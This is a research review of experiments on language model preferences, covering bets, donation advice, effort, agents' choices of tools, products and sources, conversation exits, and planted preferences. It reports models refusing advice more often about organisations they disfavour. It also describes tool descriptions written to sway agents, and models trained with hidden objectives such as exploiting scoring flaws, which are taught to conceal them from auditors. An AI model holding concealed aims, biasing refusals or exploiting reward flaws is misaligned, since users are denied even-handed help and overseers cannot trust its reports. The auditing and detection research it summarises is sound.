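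Betley and colleagues give reasons for not using the results to rank models. They tried most of their tests on Claude models first, so the final selection of tests may be unfavourable to Claude. A low score could also mean that a model keeps its values out of its answers or that it doesn't hold the relevant values. For example, a model that doesn't care where the money goes would get a perfect score on the Donation Bet.

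### Random picks that follow a preference

In the bet and company tests, the only evidence for the value is the bias it is supposed to explain. Betley and colleagues avoided this circularity in a test with 100 leisure activities, such as a hike in a state park or a hunting trip. They first asked each model to rate every activity from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to choose completely at random between two activities.

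If the choices were random, the ratings would not predict them. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. This fell to 0.53 when the model had a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, which it could have used to get random digits. It fell to 0.14 when the model had a coin-flipping tool.

The clock helped less than the coin because the models often looked at the time before choosing a rule for interpreting it. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and an expensive night at a club at 20.5. In one conversation the time ended in an even number, and the model decided that even meant the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the club, the model used a different rule that selected the mountain. A coin has an obvious convention, heads for the first option, which leaves less room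 to adjust the rule.

The ratings may partly reflect what the model thinks is good for the friends, since low-rated activities tended to be riskier, more expensive or more controversial. Betley and colleagues separately collected ratings of how good each activity would be for the user. The model's own preferences usually predicted its picks better than these ratings did, but the two sets of ratings were so similar that the question remains open.

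Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test at their highest reasoning setting, but they were clearly biased at lower settings, where they often answered without reasoning. In the Donation Bet, most models were also less biased when they reasoned for longer. This result is harder to interpret, because models reason for longer when their first estimate is on the bad side, and some of those estimates stay there.

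### From stated preferences to donation advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared preferences with behaviour on a larger scale. They first paired up 72 entities that could receive donations and asked five unnamed frontier models which of each pair they preferred. The rankings from these answers closely matched the order in which the models listed the entities directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

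They then asked the models, in separate conversations, which of two entities a user should donate to. The correlation between preference and advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlation between preference and the amount given was between 0.80 and 0.91.

These correlations are so high that the two questions may amount to the same question. A model could be reporting which of two organisations has the better reputation, both when asked which it prefers and when asked which deserves a user's money. Slama and colleagues also acknowledged in the advice prompt that the decision was subjective. They did this to reduce refusals, but it may have encouraged the models to use their own taste. The finding is still useful because it means that a preference ranking can predict recommendations to users in new conversations, but it isn't strong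 evidence that a preference interferes with advice that would otherwise have been neutral.

Refusals are more revealing because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues removed the wording they had used to discourage refusals, then repeated each question until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who asks about an organisation the model dislikes is therefore more likely to get no advice, without knowing why.

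The reasons given for refusing also changed. In refusals about the best-liked quarter of the entities, three of the models called the decision personal 96–99% of the time. For the least-liked quarter, they did so only 51–61% of the time and claimed much more often that they had to stay neutral. This may be because the disliked entities are also more controversial. Controversy could cause both the low ranking and the refusals without either causing the other. The researchers could check this by having people rate each entity for controversy and comparing entities with similar ratings.

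### Accuracy when someone else benefits

Slama and colleagues also tested a task in which the beneficiary has nothing to do with the answer. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings from correct answers to a named entity.

Models B and C answered slightly more accurately for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Model D tended to answer less accurately for entities it preferred, and Models A and E showed no clear relationship. Before running the experiment, the researchers decided that an effect in only two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

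The correlation for Model C was 0.64, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of less than one correct answer per 100 questions. The correlation can be high despite this small difference because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep it is, and averaging over 9,427 questions removes most of the scatter.

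Refusals on the same task followed a similar pattern. Model C refused more often when the money would go to an entity it liked less (a correlation of 0.69), and Model D when it would go to one it liked more (−0.54). Models A and B never refused. Model D's reversal is unlikely to be pure noise, since it appears in two separate measures. It suggests that an entity's name can affect a model's work for reasons other than the model's preference for it, and those reasons could also explain some of the effect in Model C.

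No model performed differently on longer tasks with tools, drawn from GAIA (problems for general assistants) and Cybench (hacking challenges). These tests compared only the five most and five least preferred entities and could not have detected small effects. A difference of 0.6 percentage points, as in Model C's reading accuracy, would amount to about 8 of the 1,325 GAIA runs on each side and 2 of the 400 Cybench runs. The results do make a large loss of effort unlikely.

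### Writing for a reward

An essay can nearly always be improved, unlike a correct answer to a reading question, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, used writing tasks to test whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. After ranking outcomes for each of its seven models, the study had them write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won.

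Each comparison used two texts that the same model wrote for the same assignment. One prompt offered the model a reward from the top third of its own ranking of outcomes, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the rewards, reading each pair in both orders.

Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons to check that quality could change at all. One added a plea for maximum effort to the prompt. Another told the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The last compared a harmful cause with no cause. The table shows the win rate, excluding ties, for the text named first in each heading, so 50% means no difference.

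| Task | Preferred reward over dispreferred | Plea for effort over no plea | "World-class" over "skilled" | Harmful cause over no cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant summaries | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Incident reports | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translations | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

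The confidence interval for the preferred reward runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the reward could have a small effect, but not one close to that of the plea for effort. Of the 28 combinations of model and task, 25 showed a reliable advantage for the plea and none showed one for the preferred reward.

The judges liked longer texts, which might explain some of the other effects. Essays written after a plea for effort were about 17 words longer, and those for a harmful cause were about 15 words shorter. But even after an adjustment for length, the plea improved features such as depth of argument in essays and fluency in translations, so the judges weren't just rewarding extra words.

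The results rule out several explanations for the missing effect. The models had room to improve, since they wrote better essays when given a plea for effort than when offered funding for a children's hospital. Replacing the hospital with a preferred reward brought no such improvement, and larger gaps in utility between the two rewards made no reliable difference. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

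However, one weakness of the rewards is that in three of the four groups of outcomes, both involved saving people or animals. The "dispreferred" one might be the rescue of a single cockroach or a single person, so a model could be motivated to write well for either. The fourth group, political policies, included outcomes that the models ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion, but there too a larger gap in utility didn't reliably predict a better text.

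### Do the models believe the offer?

Another possible explanation is that the models don't believe the story. A sponsor who will save 60 pandas if a translation wins a contest isn't very plausible, and a model that recognises this as fiction has no reason to try harder.

Ackerman doubts that disbelief explains the result. The harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work. When the models wrote out their reasoning, it rarely showed signs of suspicion and much more often treated the offer as real.

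The point about harmful causes is weaker than it looks, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, including fictional ones. Mentioning such a project could make a model more guarded even if it doesn't believe that anyone will pay for it. The reasoning is better evidence, though a model can treat a prompt as an exercise without writing that down. A more convincing test would let the model see the rewards happen, for example through a tool that makes a small donation after each successful round and shows a receipt before the next one.

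### Trying again to send money

One exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues did find an effect on effort. They told agents to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each agent tried before giving up. The recipients included charities, political organisations and a coffee fund. They excluded runs in which the agent refused to send the money.

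All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. In a separate question, they rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between the rating and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above around 0.5, so the result is fairly convincing for Claude, borderline for GPT and weak for Gemini.

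Claude and Gemini tried to pay most often when they could choose the recipient. In 68% of these runs, Gemini never gave up and had made about 149 attempts when the software stopped it. Betley and colleagues conclude that having a choice itself adds to persistence. A simpler possibility is that an agent with no fixed recipient can try somebody else after a payment fails, so it has more things to attempt. Comparing only repeated attempts to pay the same recipient would show which explanation is right.

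This experiment measures persistence, not the quality of the work. After three or four errors, an agent could reasonably try again or stop and ask the user what to do. In one run, Claude stopped after its third attempt to pay an animal charity and offered the user three ways to proceed. Even when stopping is reasonable, an agent that stops sooner for some recipients than for others is treating them unequally.

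### Why advice moves more than quality

Differences between the models tested can't fully explain why the experiments' results differed. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, took part in both the Donation Bet and the writing competition. It was biased in the bet but did not write reliably better for preferred rewards.

The amount of freedom in the answer explains more. The passage determines the answer to a yes-or-no reading question, so a preference can do little except cause mistakes. When a model estimates the number of spots on a giraffe, picks the best charity or decides when to stop retrying a payment, no such text determines the answer, so the model can lean one way and still give an answer that looks reasonable. But essays also leave a lot of freedom, and offering models rewards they preferred didn't improve their essays.

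The essay prompt doesn't directly link a particular answer to the outcome. The bet prompt states that any number above 30 million will help the good cause. To write a better essay for the pandas, the model would have to connect the reward with winning, winning with extra effort, and extra effort with particular changes to the text. A plea for effort supplies the middle step. A direct link would also explain the result of the payment experiment, where one more call to the tool is the obvious way to get the money to the recipient.

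Training to be helpful probably contributes too. Slama and colleagues suggest that it puts strong pressure on models to perform well whoever benefits. If so, a model's usual effort doesn't depend on the stakes, and a reward would do little to increase it. They also suggest that the rankings reflect associations learned from text, which are strong enough to influence a recommendation but too weak to sustain effort.

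Finally, the bet set a good cause against a bad one, while most of the writing prompts set a good outcome against a better one. Quality did fall when Zhou and Ackerman used harmful causes. Models may be more likely to reduce effort for a bad outcome than to increase it for a good one.

An experiment could test these explanations by using one model and making the same good and bad cause depend in turn on an estimate, a set of reading questions and an essay. If the essay did not differ between the causes, the researchers could add a line saying that the judges reward concrete examples, which would give the model a way to help the cause it favours. If the model then gave more examples for the good cause than for the bad one, that would mean it had the preference all along but lacked a way to act on it in the essay. If the added line made no difference, the explanation based on training would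 look stronger.

In experiments by Slama and colleagues, rankings based on pairwise choices predicted which organisations the models recommended and which questions they refused to answer. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found through such choices aren't necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the models. That seems right for the quality of writing in their competition, but it is too broad in general. If enough people ask a model for advice, its preferences can reduce a charity's donations even if they never make the model work harder.

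## What agents pick while working

An agent planning a trip or repairing a program picks tools, products and sources, usually from a list someone else wrote. These choices are closer to real use than a choice between two described outcomes, and they affect other people, such as the seller who gains or loses a customer. But whoever writes the list also decides how to describe each option, and the description may influence the agent's choice more than the option itself.

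### Two copies of the same tool

A language model receives a tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not its code. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the description matters. The researchers started with user requests that each came with one suitable tool. They added an exact copy of the tool, edited the copy's description, and counted how often a model used each version with the right inputs. A model could use both.

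When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. The experiments with edited descriptions therefore ran every case in both orders.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call the tool whenever possible | 71.5% / 23.6% | 49.8% / 25.4% |
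| Claims the tool is the most effective | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
| Both of these | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claims active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Names Google as the developer | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Same content in a casual tone | 47.7% / 43.6% | 36.6% / 38.4% |

When a copy combined several edits, GPT-4.1 used it about 12 times as often as the original, and Qwen used it 11 times as often.

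The preference for the edited copy in the third row is stronger than it looks. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 78.9% of those cases and the edited copy in 78.3%, so it relied on the original alone in only 0.6%. Qwen used the original in 8.5% of cases over both orders, so at most 17% in the order that favoured the original. Without the edit, the first copy was used in 76.7% of cases. One added sentence therefore overcame most of a very strong position bias.

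The models responded to instructions and claims in the tool descriptions. Both copies do the same thing, so the choices don't show a preference for what a tool does, and a change of tone made little difference, so they don't show a preference for a writing style either. Calling a tool because its description says to is obedience, whereas believing a claim that the tool is effective is credulity. The second row suggests that credulity alone has a large effect. Believing the claim is not absurd when nothing else separates the two tools, but anyone can easily write such a claim.

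Faghih and colleagues propose giving models a record of how each tool performed in earlier use. This would also make a better experiment. If the plainly described tool had the better record and the model still picked the one with the boastful description, the choice would be hard to defend as a reasonable use of limited information.

### A shop that shuffles its shelves

Products differ in more ways than two copies of a tool do, so a researcher has to vary several features at once. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shopping site that shows eight products in two rows of four. They told models to buy one product for a typical person with no particular requirements. For each of eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines, they generated 500 pages, randomly assigning positions and labels and randomly changing prices, ratings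 and numbers of reviews.

They then estimated how much each feature changes the odds of a purchase. The table shows the effect on a product that the model would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

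All three models also favoured the top row, but their preferred columns differed. If all eight products were identical, a model without position bias would buy each one 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would buy the product in the top left corner an estimated 37% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini and 11% for Claude. Claude favoured the second column of the top row, at 27%. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias, and strong position effects remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page.

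Dividing by the effect of price turns these effects into money, as in the hotel experiment. Here price enters as a logarithm, so the result is a percentage. An "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to the log-odds for Claude, and the price coefficient is −1.623, so the label offsets a price increase by a factor of

$$e^{1.060/1.623} \approx 1.92$$

or 92%. For GPT-4.1 the figure is 65%, and for Gemini 138%.

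A buyer might reasonably trust such a label, but some of the models' mistakes can't be justified that way. When one listing had a slightly better rating than otherwise identical rivals, GPT-4o failed to pick it 71.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked it. Biases can also change quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. Newer models may well have different biases, so a seller or regulator would need to repeat the test after each update.

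### Separating a product from its description

A real shop presumably gives its "Overall Pick" label to good products. An agent that often buys them may be responding to the label or to the quality, and sales records alone can't show which. In the mock shop, the same stapler had the label on some pages and not on others, so its quality can't explain the difference in sales.

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a product's description changes how often models buy it. They recorded 200 purchases per product category, had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and repeated the purchases with the same 200 page layouts. The rewritten product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the 24 combinations of model and category showed no clear change, but six showed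 large gains. For example, GPT-4.1 bought one mousepad 21.8 percentage points more often after the rewrite.

This isolates the effect of the new description but doesn't measure how much the agent favours the mousepad itself. An experimenter could measure that by swapping descriptions between products.

**A worked example.** Suppose that two mousepads, X and Y, have the same features, and that a polished description and a plain one are both true of either. The agent buys X 80% of the time when X has the polished description and 40% of the time when Y has it (invented numbers). Let $d$ be the advantage of X and $w$ the advantage of the polished wording, both in log-odds. Then

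$$d + w = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad d - w = \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = -0.41$$

which gives $d = 0.49$ and $w = 0.90$. With equal descriptions, the agent would buy X about 62% of the time. If the two mousepads were identical, it would buy the one with the polished description about 71% of the time. An observer who saw only the original page would have taken the full 80% as a preference for X.

With only two descriptions, the agent's choice may still depend on some peculiarity of one of them. A better test assigns several descriptions at random and checks whether X keeps its lead across all of them. The method fails when a description can't be true of both products. For example, if only X has a wrist rest, mentioning it gives the agent information about the product itself.

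### Treats and routine replacements

The wording of a request can change what a model picks as well as how it describes it. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of the same product. The prompt contained either a neutral statement of need or an added cue. Indulgent cues described the purchase as, for example, a treat or an upgrade, while practical cues described it as ordinary or a routine replacement. They used 100 products and showed each pair in both orders.

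The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after an indulgent cue as after a practical one. Calling the purchase a treat instead of an ordinary purchase had the largest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 248%. Using a larger model or step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce sensitivity to the cues. For example, Gemma 3 27B was roughly three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B.

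As with the hotel rooms, much of this could be good service, especially since some of the practical cues mention not overpaying. The payment cue is a stricter test. The user is described as paying either with a gift card or from a bank account, and keeps any unspent balance. The money is worth about the same either way, yet the gift card raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. People behave similarly, so a model could have learned the habit from text about them or be predicting what this user would do.

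The neutral condition comes closer to measuring the model's own default. Its rate of premium choices was on average 2.8 times closer to the indulgent rate than to the practical one. For example, if the indulgent rate were 68% and the practical rate 30%, the neutral rate would be 58%. Models therefore seem to lean towards premium products until a prompt makes the purchase sound practical. To count as a preference, this lean would also have to appear with other neutral wordings and other ways of describing the products, since a language model wrote all the descriptions here.

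### The name above the article

An agent that searches the web also chooses which sources to pass on. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models by attributing the same content to different sources. In one task, a model read two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. The larger models clearly preferred certain outlets, mostly the same ones, while several of the smallest had hardly any preference. Some coding agents similarly grade answers by the name of the model behind them.

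An outlet's name is fair evidence of its journalistic standards, especially when the stories are otherwise equal. The models also took the subject into account, choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They seem to have relied more on knowledge of the journal than on a general preference for it.

Other results are harder to defend because they depended on how the source was described. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. Models also weighed a source's age differently when the prompt gave its founding date instead of its age in years.

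A second experiment used three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Khan and colleagues hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. They chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

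This is the same kind of test as the mousepad swap, but with real articles. Researchers can't infer a model's political preferences directly from the articles it recommends, because some of the apparent preference is for the outlets. The models already chose right-leaning articles less often based on content alone, and adding the outlets' names widened the gap.

Telling models not to be biased towards any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left and centre sources. But when GPT-4.1 Nano was told to prioritise price while choosing between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Similarly, models in the mock shop followed an instruction to care about price but not one to ignore position. Users can probably control an agent's choices better by telling it what to consider than by telling it what to ignore.

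### Leaving the conversation

Tools, products and sources are all means of finishing a job. An exit lets the model stop instead. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, offered one in three ways:

- A tool that the model could call if it would prefer to switch to a new conversation.
- A fixed word that it could write for the same purpose.
- A message inserted after each answer, which asked whether the model felt upset or uncomfortable or would simply prefer to switch, and told it to reply with one of two symbols.

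Ensign and colleagues had three open-weight models continue real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The models chose to leave between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations. After correcting for two problems, the researchers estimate that the true range is 0.06% to 7%.

One problem is that another model had written the earlier replies. In a separate test, models left up to four times as often after replies by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as after their own, and it is unclear why. The other problem is that models sometimes misunderstood the question about leaving. With the inserted message, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to leave 8,319 conversations, but 1,852 of these exits (22%) were false. For example, when the user had asked for a translation or a rewrite, the model treated the question as the next text to work on.

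Even after correction, the highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, partly because the models differ and partly because the methods do. The same model also left different conversations depending on which of the three methods it was given. Rewording a single method mattered less, mostly changing how often models left rather than which kinds of conversation they left. A preference that depends this much on the method of leaving is hard to summarise in one rate.

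The order of the two symbols also affected the models' choices. On 59 neutral prompts, Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B chose to leave 59% of the time when the prompt mentioned leaving first and 11% when it mentioned staying first. Claude 3.5 Haiku's position bias changed direction between parts of the test set, so a constant correction for position would not remove it.

The exits also had no effect, as the standard prompts stated, so these choices were hypothetical. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes acted as if the exit worked, calling the tool 5 to 15 times without effect before answering the user as requested.

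Ensign and colleagues also gave the same model a useless control tool that returned a random word, and the model sometimes used it to avoid answering. A call to the exit tool may therefore show only that the model prefers some alternative to answering. Offering the exit tool together with a tool for declining a single request would help distinguish a preference for exiting from a preference for not answering.

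Leaving and refusing seem to be different, though. In up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, a model chose to leave without refusing. For two of the methods, this figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the rate of leaving by the separately measured rate of not refusing. With jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, models tended to refuse less often but leave more often. In one case, the rate of leaving without refusing reached 34%, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. One interpretation is that a jailbreak suppresses the refusal without removing whatever disposes the model against the request.

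Some commercial systems have let models end conversations. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do so, but its instructions reportedly told it to leave during a confrontation, so its exits mostly showed that it followed instructions. Claude Opus 4 was given a working exit in 2025 as a welfare measure, but was told to use it only as a last resort. A low rate of use would therefore be weak evidence of how often the model would leave if it were free to. An experiment would be more informative than either case if it offered a working exit, randomly assigned one of several descriptions of it, and gave no advice on when to use it.

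### Values in ordinary conversations

Records of ordinary use avoid artificial setups like the exit message and the mock shop. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic drew 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. A Claude model then labelled the values in each one. A value was any consideration of what is good or important that appeared to guide an answer. If a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

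This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many others depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time, though this only confirms that the labels describe the answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's answers.

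The larger problem is that nobody controlled what users asked. Suppose Claude raises historical accuracy in 40% of conversations about history and 1% of all others. If history makes up 5% of conversations, the overall rate is 2.95%. If a new school term raises that share to 10%, the rate becomes 4.9%, even though Claude's disposition hasn't changed.

Users also express values, and when Claude supported a user who had done so, it expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. Claude may have shared the value, or it may just have been polite or helpful, since a user who asks for authentic marketing copy should get it. The record doesn't include Claude's answer to the same request without the word "authentic".

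Conversations in which Claude disagreed with the user are more informative. In the 3.0% of conversations where Claude strongly resisted the user's values, it expressed the same value as the user only 1.2% of the time, and more often stated its own values openly, such as harm prevention or intellectual honesty. Claude went against what the user wanted, so it wasn't simply agreeing. It may have been following its training to refuse harmful requests, since many of these conversations involved users trying to obtain harmful or explicit material. That training may well have given Claude a stable disposition, but these cases are little evidence of what it values on harmless subjects.

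Researchers could add the missing comparison by replaying requests from a public collection of conversations with one detail changed. For example, they could write two versions of a request for a speech about a disputed battle, one from a user who stresses accuracy and one from a user who wants only to move an audience. If Claude corrected the same false claim in both, its concern for accuracy would not come only from the user.

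## Planted preferences and measurements inside the model

In nearly every experiment so far, researchers inferred a preference from choices or answers and had no independent way to check it. One such check is to train a known preference into a model and see whether a method finds it. Another is to look at the numbers the model computes internally before it answers.

### Random tastes for Macbeth and Thor

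Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and a random weight between −100 and 100 set how much the character cared about each. The character chose the option with the higher total

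$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on it, converted to a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 54 − 64 = −10, while one with 0.3 and 0.2 scores 18 − 16 = 2. Macbeth therefore chooses the smaller condo with lower ceilings, which we would not predict from common sense.

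Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character, without mentioning the weights in the training examples. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights as numbers.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
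|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights estimated from choices and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the model before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after extra training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights estimated from choices came close to the planted ones, which is encouraging for choice experiments. Buchanan and Foster similarly trained a level of risk aversion into Llama and recovered it from new portfolios. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which attributes mattered, and someone studying why models avoid real estate tasks doesn't.

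The self-reports were informative but much less accurate. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the weights. Common sense can't explain the correlation, because the untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights. The models also made their choices and reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices. Plunkett and colleagues took the method from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and others trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. Those models could also describe their tendency, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it.

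Plunkett and colleagues leave open two explanations for how the models do this. The models may have some access to their own decision process, or the training that changed their choices may also have changed how they describe themselves.

The extra training used correct reports for half of the characters, and the test used the other half. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had no planted preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is the closest to ordinary preferences, but common sense is also hardest to rule out as an explanation here. A model that assumes most people like large condos will probably choose large condos and also report a high weight for size. A useful control would be to have a different model guess the weights. If its guesses were as accurate, the reports would contain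 no special self-knowledge.

### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Plunkett's training examples contained choices, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and others passed on a preference through unrelated text. They prompted one model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the resulting numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes acquired the trait and named cats as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

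The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to the GPT models.

Whatever the mechanism, a developer who searched the training data for cats would find nothing, so the subject of a model's training text is an unreliable guide to what the model will prefer. The experiment also separates preference from style unusually well, because a list of numbers has almost no vocabulary or tone to copy. But naming a favourite animal is only a stated preference. To test whether the numbers also changed what the student selects, researchers could offer it a choice between a task about cats and a task about dogs.

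### Finding a preference the model won't admit to

A harder test is to plant an aim in a model, train the model to conceal it, and have investigators look for it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and others gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how answers are scored. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

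People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to act as an invented model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which produced 56 models.

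The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model for up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as success. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue varied texts without a chat format | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
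| A helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even with ten guesses, an investigator using only chat failed about two times in three to find a behaviour known to be present, so a failure to find a preference is weak evidence that none exists. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

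One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found it through chat alone. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated staff of different companies, which revealed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The low score for honesty steering suggests that it may be an unreliable way to get candid self-reports. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions.

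Only some of the 14 behaviours are preferences in the sense used here. Growing peppier as a conversation goes on is a change in style, whereas subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions changes what the model selects. Counterfactual prompts seem well suited to detecting this bias towards Russia, because an investigator could ask the same policy question about Russia and about another country. None of the tools in the study was built around such comparisons or around paired choices, so the 56 models would be a good test of how well those methods work.

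### How planted preferences differ from ordinary ones

Planted preferences are probably easier to detect from a model's activations than preferences that come from realistic training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had each trained for one narrow purpose. An AI agent could work out what the training had been about by comparing activations from before and after it, even on unrelated text. The paper calls the resulting biases "artificially strong" compared with those from realistic training, where varied data and many objectives would leave weaker and more scattered signals. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

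In another respect, planted preferences can be harder to find than ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, while nobody has an obvious reason to train a model to hide its taste for leisure questions. Success rates on planted behaviours therefore can't serve as estimates for ordinary preferences, since they could be too high or too low. They are more useful for comparing tools, but only if the ranking of the tools holds across several kinds of training. In *AuditBench*, the ranking often changed with the kind of training. On the hardest group of models, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than with chat alone.

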